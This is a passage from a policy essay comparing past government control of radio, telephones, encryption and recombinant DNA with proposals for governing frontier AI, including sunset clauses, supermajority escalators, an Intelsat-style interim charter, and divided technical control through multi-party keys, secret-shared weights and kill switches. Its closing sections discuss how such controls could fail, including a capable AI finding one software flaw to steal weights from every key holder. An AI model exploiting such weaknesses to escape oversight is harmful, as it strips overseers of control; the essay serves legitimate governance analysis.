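The Navy lost its bid to own the radio industry, but it had a large say in who did and kept the British out. After the war, British Marconi offered General Electric about $3 million for 24 advanced transmitters, then another $1 million toward development costs, according to *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963). The Navy opposed the sale and encouraged General Electric to set up an American company. The new company, RCA, took over American Marconi's assets, and its charter limited foreigners to 20% of the stock. Janson and Yoo describe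 the result as a government-sanctioned monopoly.

The government needed a new law to take over the telephones, so Congress passed a resolution in July 1918 that let the president take control of the wires if national security required it. Wilson had assured legislators that he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike, but he used it six days after signing the resolution, with no strike under way. Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who took charge of the system, had argued for government ownership for years. He predicted that the wires "never will be returned to private control" if his department ran them well.

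The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network. Burleson's second order told all managers and employees to carry on as before, and in December he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. The government guaranteed the usual dividend of AT&T, the dominant telephone company, and agreed to cover its losses. Burleson had formal authority and taxpayers bore the financial risk, but AT&T's people kept most of the technical control.

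Government operation soon became unpopular. Costs had risen sharply during the war, so Burleson raised rates, which angered customers who had expected a nonprofit service to be cheaper. Courts in ten states blocked some of the increases. On June 2, 1919, the Supreme Court ruled for the government by eight votes to one, but the ruling gave state regulators another reason to want the takeover to end. By then AT&T, the smaller companies and the labor unions did too. Congress voted to return the wires, and the owners got them back at midnight on July 31, exactly a year after the takeover. The government paid just over $13 million to cover losses.

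The time limit in the law had little direct effect. The takeover was due to end when the United States ratified a peace treaty, but the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and a separate peace with Germany did not take effect until late 1921. Burleson could legally have kept the telephones for two more years. Janson and Yoo argue that the promise of a temporary takeover still made an extension harder to defend, which seems right, because opponents could accuse Burleson of breaking that promise. Cost was another obstacle to permanent ownership. A wartime memorandum, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, put the physical value of AT&T's network at about $1.2 billion, when the war was already straining the country's finances.

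The government had also taken over the railroads, and it controlled them for more than two years, twice as long as it controlled the telephones. The railroads' owners liked the rates that the government set and their unions liked the wages, so neither was in a hurry to see federal control end. Governments seem to find it easier to keep control of an industry when the people in it benefit.

AT&T came out of the takeover stronger. Burleson had pressed competing telephone companies to merge, reversing several years of policy meant to protect AT&T's rivals. In 1921, Congress made such mergers easier, provided a regulator approved them.

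### Encryption as a munition

Governments controlled most of the world's strong encryption until the 1970s. In 1976 and 1977, academic researchers published methods that let strangers communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. By the early 1990s anyone with a personal computer could use these methods, and Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free program called PGP that soon spread abroad. The methods weakened governments' existing control over encryption, and officials had to decide how much of that control to defend.

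The United States classed encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a license from the State Department to export them. The NSA, whose work includes breaking foreign codes, strongly influenced which licenses the department granted. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country. But making two versions of a product is expensive, so some companies sold the weaker export version to everyone.

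Weak here usually meant a key of 40 bits, which companies could export fairly easily from 1992. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion keys

2⁵⁶ ≈ 72,000 trillion keys

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed that even 56-bit keys were too short. A machine it built for less than $250,000 found one in 56 hours by testing about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. By then, an export rule that had protected the NSA's ability to read foreign messages also left ordinary users exposed to criminals.

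In November 1996, President Clinton took commercial encryption off the State Department's munitions list and put its export under the Commerce Department. In his memorandum (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1996), he gave as reasons the growing civilian use of encryption and the market's importance to the American economy. The Export Administration Act was in one of its lapses at the time, so Commerce drew its authority from a declared emergency, as Clinton (1996) told Congress in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls*.

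The move gave exporters less freedom than it appeared to. Clinton's executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), let the Commerce Department refuse a license even if a foreign company already sold an equivalent product, and barred courts from reviewing the evidence about foreign products. It also gave the Justice Department a vote on disputed licenses. Officials hoped to use the controls to promote *key recovery*, in which someone keeps a spare key that police can obtain. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery.

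The same order said that Commerce must control encryption software because of what it can do, not because of any information it contains. This wording was meant to help the government defend itself in a free speech lawsuit. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it online. The government told him he needed an export license, so he sued. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment, and she later found the licensing rules unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999.

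But the courts never settled the question. A judge in Washington had sided with the government in a similar case in 1996. In September 1999 the full appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the court ruled. Bernstein's lawsuit put pressure on officials, who risked losing all control over published code, but no final judgment forced them to act.

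The White House had announced the change on September 16, two weeks before the appeals court withdrew the ruling. Under the rules that followed in January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers nearly anywhere, usually after a single technical review. They could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments (summarized in U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations*, 2000). Programmers could post open-source code online as long as they told the government where it was. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) kept the restrictions on seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. In October the bureau loosened the rules again, mainly for exports to allies.

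Foreign competition and commercial demand probably did more than the courts to end the strict controls. A June 1999 survey by George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so the rules were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreigners. Online shops and banks also needed strong encryption. Even so, the controls lasted more than 20 years after researchers published the main ideas behind it, and almost nine years after PGP made it available for free.

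### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus, or a new resistance to antibiotics, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop the most worrying experiments until they understood the risks better.

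Berg's group had no legal authority, but almost all scientists seem to have respected the moratorium. The field was small, and few laboratories had the skills to do the experiments. Anyone who ignored the moratorium would also have had trouble publishing the results or getting another grant.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the danger. For riskier experiments, scientists would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The participants also agreed that a few of the most dangerous experiments should wait.

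The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Its authority came from its grants, which a university could lose for breaking the rules. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines, although many promised to follow them. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to cover everyone, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. Some local governments were stricter. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months and then passed its own law.

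The NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially in January 1979 and several more times after that. By about 1983, most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary precautions. Scientists had found that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria survived poorly in the human gut, and that DNA from one tumor virus was much less infectious inside bacteria than in the virus itself. The research had also become commercially valuable. Genentech, founded in 1976, had used bacteria to produce human insulin, which regulators approved for sale in 1982.

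Both the evidence and the commercial pressure favored looser rules, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The scientists who assessed the danger also wanted to do the experiments, the kind of self-interest Elster worried about in people who draft constitutions. But their judgment has held up well, because nobody has traced a serious outbreak to the experiments they feared in 1974. The organizers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes largely off the agenda, so the good outcome is little evidence of whether scientists would have handled those subjects equally well.

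Some oversight of genetic engineering did not loosen with time. In 1984 a federal judge blocked the first planned outdoor release of engineered bacteria because the NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects. The NIH's advisory committee also began overseeing gene therapy, and kept a role in reviewing individual trials until 2019.

### What made control last

| | Who took control | Authority | How long it lasted | What loosened it | What remained |
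|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | The Army, then a civilian commission | War powers, then the 1946 Act | 12 years before private companies could own reactors; over 80 years so far for weapons | Demand for nuclear power, but only for civilian uses | Government control of weapons, licensing of reactors, secrecy |
| Radio | The Navy | A 1912 law on wartime powers | Nearly three years | Opposition from industry and a new Congress | RCA, and some commercial traffic on Navy stations |
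| Telephones | The Post Office | A temporary law of 1918 | One year | Higher rates and the loss of political allies | A stronger AT&T |
| Encryption | The State Department and NSA, then Commerce | An arms export law, then emergency powers | More than 20 years after the academic breakthroughs | Foreign products, commercial demand and pressure from lawsuits | Technical reviews and limits on some countries |
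| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, then the NIH | A voluntary agreement, then conditions on grants | Seven months for the moratorium, about six years for strict guidelines | Evidence of lower risk, and demand from scientists and companies | Looser guidelines |

Scarce materials seem to have mattered most in keeping control. The government's control lasted longest over weapons that need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are still very hard to make. Secrecy worked much less well. Soviet spies got the bomb's design within weeks of its completion, and academics worked out modern encryption for themselves. But atomic weapons are also far more destructive than the other technologies, and most people would want a government to control them even if the materials were cheap. This comparison can't show whether control lasted because the materials were scarce or because the weapons were so destructive.

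A statute did not guarantee lasting control. Burleson lost the telephones within a year despite a clear law and a victory in the Supreme Court, while a version of the biologists' rules survives without a law behind it. A statute probably helps most when Congress sets no end date, as in 1946, because opponents then need a majority to change anything. It also helps if few voters notice how the control hurts them. Telephone customers saw the cost on every bill, but hardly anybody noticed the harm from weak encryption.

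Commercial interests pushed for less government control of every technology in the table, and they usually got much of what they wanted. Foreign rivals undermined the case for export controls on encryption, but the Soviet bomb made Americans more willing to accept secrecy and government control. Courts upheld the telephone takeover, put pressure on officials over encryption, and tightened oversight of genetic engineering, but they did not end any of these arrangements by themselves.

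Even when the government gave up control, it did not restore the earlier distribution of power. RCA and AT&T both gained from decisions officials made while in charge. The lasting change for AT&T was that it faced less competition after the government returned the telephones.

### Why four cases cannot give a rate

These histories are too few to show how often governments keep control. Suppose governments kept it in one case out of four, counting radio and telephones together. Even if the four were a random sample of all technological jumps, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from less than 1% to about 81%.

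The four cases aren't a random sample, either. They are famous partly because people fought over them, and historians would have had less to write about a control that no one contested. All four are also American, which matters a lot for telephones. Britain's government took over its main telephone company shortly before the war and kept the network until 1984. Janson and Yoo note that almost every other country also chose public ownership. Replacing one of the four cases with the internet's naming system or the satellite organization Intelsat could change the tally too.

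The answer also depends on which uses of a technology we consider. The government kept control of atomic weapons, but in 1954 it began to give up control of nuclear power stations.

### Where AI differs

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium, because very few factories can make them. But the US government owned the uranium plants from the start, whereas private companies already own most of the chips that run frontier models and use similar ones for ordinary business. Thieves can also make unlimited copies of stolen model weights, which is impossible with plutonium. Chip controls might still last, but they would give the government less control than the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did.

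A government that took over a frontier developer would probably depend on its staff as heavily as Burleson depended on AT&T's. But telephone technology changed little during his year in charge, while a frontier model can be out of date within months. Janson and Yoo conclude that governments run networks best when the technology is stable and needs little new investment, and neither is true of frontier AI. The Manhattan Project is a strong counterexample, since the government built an expensive new industry in three years. However, the government was making weapons for its own use in wartime and had no customers who could object to the price.

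The biologists' moratorium is an encouraging precedent for a pause, but the NIH could enforce the rules that followed because it paid for much of the research. Frontier developers raise their money privately, so a government would need another way to enforce rules on them. Biologists could also test a strain of bacteria, find it fairly safe and relax the rules permanently. Showing that one AI model is safe gives much less assurance about the next, because it may have abilities that nobody has tested.

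The history of encryption controls is a good guide to what may happen with open-weight models. Once people abroad can download a model or build one as good, export rules mainly hurt American companies, and officials will find the rules harder to defend each year. That history is a poorer guide to closed models, because their developers can cut off access at any time, whereas anyone could run PGP on a home computer. A government that can give orders to the developer can therefore keep control for much longer than it could over encryption, at least until a rival offers something as good.

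## Designs meant to make power return

Legislators who give a government that kind of control can decide in advance how it will end. They can set an expiry date, make each extension harder to win, or promise a new negotiation. They can also divide the technical means of control so that a government refusing to give up its power cannot run the system alone.

### Sunset clauses and routine renewal

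A *sunset clause* ends a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Supporters need a majority to keep the power, so it lapses if legislators deadlock. Without the clause, the power continues until opponents pass a repeal, usually over a president's veto.

This protection disappears if the person who uses the power can also renew it, as presidents can with national emergencies. The Brennan Center's list implies an annual renewal rate of about 98% for emergencies declared from 2001 to 2015. The 1976 Act required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. But *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, says presidents have routinely renewed emergencies without any deliberation in Congress.

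POGO wants emergencies to expire after 30 days unless Congress votes to extend them, with another vote required every year after that. The same rules would cover the dozens of emergencies already in force. Bills with these reforms had support from both parties in the 2023–24 Congress, but none became law.

Sunsets that Congress must vote to extend have a better but still mixed record. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two, and narrowed one in 2015 after Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Both lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after Congress created them.

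A more recent case is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, including their messages to and from Americans. Congress passed it in 2008 and had always renewed it in time. This year some legislators insisted that the FBI should need a warrant to look at Americans' messages, and in April they agreed to only ten more days (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reports that Democrats then turned against renewal because President Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. A House vote failed (DiMolfetta, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, 2026), and the law expired on June 13.

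Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, explains that the surveillance continued after the law expired because existing court orders let the agencies keep collecting for nine more months, until March 17, 2027. The lapse still strengthened the reformers, and Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform. But two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives in January.

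A sunset clause for an AI power should therefore cover both the orders officials have already issued and the power to issue new ones. A 30-day limit like POGO's would not have shortened the 18-day export order against Anthropic, but it could have set an end date for the Commerce Department's power to reimpose it.

Some AI rules should not expire. If Congress can't agree on whether officials should be able to halt a model by letter, letting that power lapse is a reasonable default. But if a duty to report incidents had an expiry date, developers who disliked it could end it just by persuading enough legislators to block a renewal vote.

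### Ackerman's escalator

Legislatures can make a habit of renewing powers too, as the French parliament did when it extended its state of emergency six times after the Paris attacks. In 2004 Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a remedy he called the *supermajoritarian escalator*. Each extension of an emergency would need a larger majority than the one before, up to 80%.

The executive could act alone for a week, or for two weeks at most if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, the first two-month extension would need a 60% majority, the second 70%, and every later one 80%.

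Suppose the governing party has 57 of 100 seats, all its members support the emergency, and everyone votes.

| Stage | How long it lasts | Votes needed | Votes needed from the 43 opposition members | Members who can end it by voting no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive alone | 1 to 2 weeks | None | None | None |
| First vote | 2 to 3 months | 51 | None | 50 |
| Second vote | 2 months | 60 | 3 | 41 |
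| Third vote | 2 months | 70 | 13 | 31 |
| Every later vote | 2 months each | 80 | 23 | 21 |

The governing party can sustain the emergency alone for about three and a half months at most. After six to eight months, it needs votes from more than half of the opposition. Ackerman expected this to restrain the government from the start, since it would soon depend on its opponents. Opposition members could also vote for the emergency while the public was frightened and against it a few months later without looking weak.

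A government that needs its opponents' votes has more reason to hide its mistakes from them. Ackerman would therefore give the opposition a majority on the oversight committees, with full and immediate access to government documents. He would also have an opposition member lead an inquiry that reports within a year of the emergency's end.

The government also couldn't end an emergency and use a simple majority to declare a new one the next day, because the threshold for a new declaration would fall by one step every two months. This only partly closes the loophole. A party with 57 seats that lost the 60% vote would have to wait only two months before a simple majority was enough again, so it could hold emergency powers for two or three months out of every four or five.

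South Africa's constitution has a simpler escalator. A state of emergency lasts up to 21 days, the National Assembly can extend it for up to three months by a simple majority, and every later extension needs 60%. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the governing party had 230 of the 400 seats, so it would have needed ten votes from other parties for a second extension. The government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which a minister could extend each month without a vote, and it lasted two years. Avoiding the vote was probably not the only reason, because a state of disaster gave the government less power to suspend basic rights. Still, an escalator does little to limit officials who can get most of what they need from another law.

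The law professor Laurence Tribe, writing with Patrick Gudridge, objected to the whole approach. Their reply to Ackerman, *The anti-emergency Constitution*, criticized the idea that a constitution should allow periods when leaders may do whatever they think will save the nation. Ackerman thought that judges would bend the ordinary rules in a crisis anyway, and that their rulings would then remain as precedent.

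A minority might also end an emergency while the danger is still real. Ackerman criticized Poland's constitution for a similar risk, because it limits an emergency to 90 days and one 60-day extension whatever the circumstances. He argued that this tempts a government facing a real threat to break the law. His own scheme is more flexible, but once an extension requires 80% of the vote, 21 members out of 100 can still block it.

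This is a serious problem for AI, since a dangerous model does not become safer after six months. The escalator would work well for a general power to act before Congress has passed a suitable law, because losing that power would give its supporters a reason to pass one. It would work poorly for an order against a particular dangerous model, and a court that can look at the evidence should decide when such an order ends.

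### Intelsat's interim terms

The United States once gave up a dominant position in a new technology, satellite communications, because it had promised to renegotiate. The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) set up the first global communications satellite system, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) covers its history in detail.

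In 1961 the Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, but the United States led in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick success and influence in developing countries. AT&T was planning its own satellite system, which would mainly have served rich countries. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to build a global system with other countries. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in August 1964.

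Each country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They included long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share of the votes to 60.1%. New members could reduce that share only to 50.5%, so the United States could always block a decision.

However, the United States could not make fourteen kinds of important decision alone. These needed its votes plus another 12.5% of the total. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so it also needed some European support. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. European countries acting together could therefore delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

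The system reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Negotiations on permanent terms began in February of that year, and the new agreements took effect in 1973.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1%, and never below 50.5% | At most 40%, whatever its usage |
| Management | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
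| Main bodies | One committee with votes weighted by usage | An assembly with one vote per country, and two bodies with weighted votes |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

The American negotiators knew in 1964 that they would probably lose influence later. They accepted this because the early choices mattered most to them, especially the choice of high-orbit satellites that stay above the same point on the ground. Poor countries could use these satellites with fairly simple ground stations, while AT&T's plan needed more satellites and more expensive stations. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but didn't have the technology. They settled for the best terms they could get and a promise of new terms later, because they expected to be in a stronger position by then.

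The promise was believable for the same reason. Unlike the rising side in a commitment problem, the United States expected its lead to shrink. It also needed other countries to build or allow ground stations, and to vote to reserve radio frequencies in an international body where every country had one vote. Breaking the promise would have damaged the network it wanted.

The interim agreements aimed for permanent terms by the start of 1970 but stayed in force until those terms were ready, so a three-year delay extended American control by three years. A better agreement for AI would make the leading country's votes fall automatically at the deadline, which would give that country a reason to finish negotiating.

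Forethought acknowledges that AI differs from satellites. AI is more important to the military, and private companies lead the research, whereas the US government developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled all American launches. But the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that TSMC can't replace. Very large benefits from AI might also make it easier to offer every country a worthwhile share.

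The most important difference between Intelsat and AI is probably the direction in which power would shift. If AI speeds up its own development, the leading country may be much stronger when the new negotiations begin. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Unlike a satellite link, an AI system also works without a partner abroad. Intelsat shows that a leading power can keep a promise to give up influence later when it still needs its partners, but it is a single case and weak evidence about a leader that no longer needs them.

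### A one-month pause and a convention

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes negotiating just before AI progress speeds up sharply. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month once AI crossed a defined threshold. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties for an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI improves itself very quickly.

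A panel of experts would use technical benchmarks, AI investment and economic data to decide when AI had crossed the threshold. Ideally this would happen before any system seriously threatened human control and before one country was far ahead, but late enough for politicians to see that the danger was close. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights. The treaties would cover AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and any rights that AI systems should have.

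One advantage is a clear starting point for a gradual process, which would make it easier for governments and the public to act. The delegates would also know more than today's negotiators and could get help from better AI. A month is short enough to be politically possible, and the convention could extend the pause if it needed more time.

MacAskill considers several objections:

- **The United States would have little reason to stop while it was ahead.** MacAskill replies that a pause would reduce the risk of theft, attacks and supply cuts by other countries, and that national leaders may fear an intelligence explosion themselves.
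- **The treaties would be unenforceable if one country soon became dominant.** The convention could require further development to happen in an international project, and the United States might keep its word even if nobody could force it to.
- **The plan fits only some speeds of progress.** An explosion lasting days would be over before the delegates arrived. MacAskill thinks months or a few years is more likely, and sees little harm in holding a convention that turns out to be unnecessary.
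- **Governments should write the rules now.** MacAskill considers this the best alternative, but argues that later negotiators will have better information and that a planned convention would encourage people to prepare drafts.

The reply about enforcement is the weakest, because the international project would face the same problem. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also says it is unclear whether enforcement and the technical details would work in practice.

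The United States' lead over its rivals may be smaller than the plan assumes. MacAskill expects it to be well over a month. Measured against the best Chinese open-weight model, the lead is only two to three months, so a one-month pause could erase a third to a half of it if China kept going.

A month is also very little time to write treaties. The interim Intelsat agreements were signed two years after the 1962 law. Delegates at San Francisco finished the United Nations Charter in two months in 1945, but the great powers had prepared a draft the year before. MacAskill's convention would probably need nearly complete drafts on its first day.

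The threshold could be harder to agree on than the pause. METR's estimates of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress varied so much with the method that a panel could reasonably have either called the convention or waited. Companies and governments would have put heavy pressure on the panel either way.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a much longer halt to dangerous AI development, lasting until it can proceed without catastrophic risks. This suits a danger that doesn't fade with time better than a one-month limit does. But somebody has to decide when the condition is met, and governments that benefited from the halt could refuse for decades to agree that it has been.

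### An interim charter for an AI project

Forethought argues that if governments build AGI together, their agreement on how to govern the project should last only for a limited time. Nobody yet knows how to govern a world with AGI, and people should be able to design something better after more thought and with the AI's help. A temporary agreement would also make rules written in a hurry less likely to become permanent.

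Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty based on Intelsat. The project would pay one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need its approval for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. China could join later. Permanent arrangements would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

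The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that accepted the project's limits. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. The United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights or changing the rules the AI follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

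The founders' consent is a more important check than the two-thirds vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes (67.5%), enough to reach two-thirds by itself. It would still need the consent of five of the other eight founders. But the draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote, so governments that adopted it as written could lose the main limit on American power.

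One objection is that the United States has no need to share. Forethought replies that the country would get money, talent and a secure supply of chips, and would still control most decisions. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. Forethought admits that many such threats are far outside current politics, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

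Critics could also say that the project would be slow, prone to leaks or too powerful. Limiting the allies' role to a few major decisions should reduce delay. Security is a harder problem, because involving more governments means more people could leak secrets. A monopoly would give the project more time for safety work, but it would also concentrate power that competing companies now share. Sharing control among several governments reduces that danger only as long as the allies can stop the United States.

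The five-year deadline may come too late for that. If AI made progress ten times faster, five years would bring 50 years of progress at today's pace, and the country with the most control at the start might no longer need its partners. The draft also doesn't specify what happens if members miss the deadline. Forethought calls its proposal tentative, and the details are easy to fix. For example, negotiators could set the deadline before AGI and transfer votes automatically if they failed to agree.

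### Dividing technical control

A government that still runs the machines can ignore an expired mandate. Some designs therefore split physical or cryptographic control of the machines among several parties.

Nuclear weapons provide an early example. In the late 1950s the United States based Thor missiles in Britain, where a British officer had to turn one key to launch the missile and an American officer had to turn another to arm the warhead. For some other weapons, shared control was mostly a formality. In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a lone American soldier with a rifle. The United States then began fitting its weapons in Europe with locks that needed a code.

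Since 2010, ICANN has used a secret key to sign the data in the internet's root zone so that computers can detect forgeries. At least three of seven trusted people from the internet community must normally help unlock the equipment that holds the key. In February 2020, a faulty safe delayed a signing ceremony for several days, but this caused no disruption because ICANN had prepared signatures in advance. Any AI system that needs several approvals should also be able to tolerate such delays.

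The machines that run an AI model could block any update unless the developer, a regulator and an outside auditor have all signed it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a US government project should need approval from a board of technical experts before it trains new models or gives a system more permissions. Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Both senior leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and staff would have protected ways to report danger.

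OpenAI's directors had binding authority in 2023 but still could not prevent Sam Altman's return as CEO after they fired him. A board like this would therefore be stronger if the computers could not start a training run without its key. The people who maintain the computers might still install software that doesn't check for the key, but staff would likely notice the change, so it helps if they can call a pause.

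Governments could also share a model's weights. Giving each one a complete copy would stop any government from cutting off the others, but every copy could be stolen or retrained. Under Forethought's plan, each founder would instead hold one part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

*Secret sharing*, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, can divide the decryption key in this way among nine governments. Each government would keep one point on a curve that hides the key. Just as two points are needed to determine a straight line, six points are needed to determine this curve, so any six governments could recover the key together, but any five would learn nothing about it from their points.

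Suppose spies have a 10% chance of stealing what any one government holds, independently of the others. If nine governments each hold a complete copy of the model, the chance that spies get it is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. If each government instead holds one part of a key, and unlocking the model takes six parts, the chance is about 1 in 16,000. The governments can still unlock the model if three of them lose their parts or refuse to cooperate.

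These numbers protect stored weights much better than weights in use. A normal computer has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy it. Special chips can make copying harder, but Forethought proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible". Sharing access to a running model is easier but protects partners less, because the operator can cut them off as suddenly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5.

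Independent shutdown rights don't depend on keeping the weights secret. Forethought would put half of the project's computing power outside the United States and give the leaders of all nine founding members access to kill switches. If any one leader could stop the project, and each had a 5% chance per year of doing so needlessly, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be 37% a year. Requiring two leaders to agree would cut this to about 7%, but no government could then stop the project alone.

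A country hosting the computers that run an AI could disconnect a foreign kill switch. A safer design would make the computers stop unless several countries frequently sign permission for them to continue, much as OpenAI's servers stop if its Control Room system fails. The location of the chips is a simpler safeguard, because the host country can cut the data center's electricity without trusting anybody's software. However, that won't stop a copy of the AI running elsewhere.

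### Which devices would survive another jump

Sunset clauses and escalators require only a date and a vote, so they would probably still work after another jump in AI capability. But if progress sped up sharply, deadlines such as the draft treaty's five-year limit could become much too long. Legislators could make a power expire on a fixed date or when AI reached a set capability, whichever came first. They would still need somebody independent to measure that capability.

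Interim charters are more fragile because they depend on partners keeping control of something the leader needs. Control of chipmaking machines is probably the best leverage today. Forethought notes that this leverage could disappear if the United States built its own supply chain, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. MacAskill's convention would begin at the right time, but it could happen only once, and its treaties would need their own way of dealing with the next jump in AI capability.

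Better hacking could defeat divided keys. The estimate of 1 in 16,000 assumes that stealing from one government makes it no easier to steal from another. If all nine used the same software, an AI that found one flaw could steal from them all on the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI's cryptographic findings in December are a reason not to rely on a single method of encryption. A jump in capability could also make the protected model obsolete if someone trained a better one outside the agreement, and the founders' control over it would then matter much less.

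Physical control of chips and electricity looks more durable, because even a very capable AI needs hardware. This control would weaken if new methods let a powerful model run on ordinary computers.

Every arrangement that needs several people's approval also depends on them understanding what they approve. A minister with one of nine keys would have to rely on embedded evaluators or other experts to judge an update, and at some point the experts might not understand the updates either. If the key holders refused every update they could not understand, the project could fall behind its competitors, so they would be under pressure to approve updates as routinely as presidents renew states of emergency.
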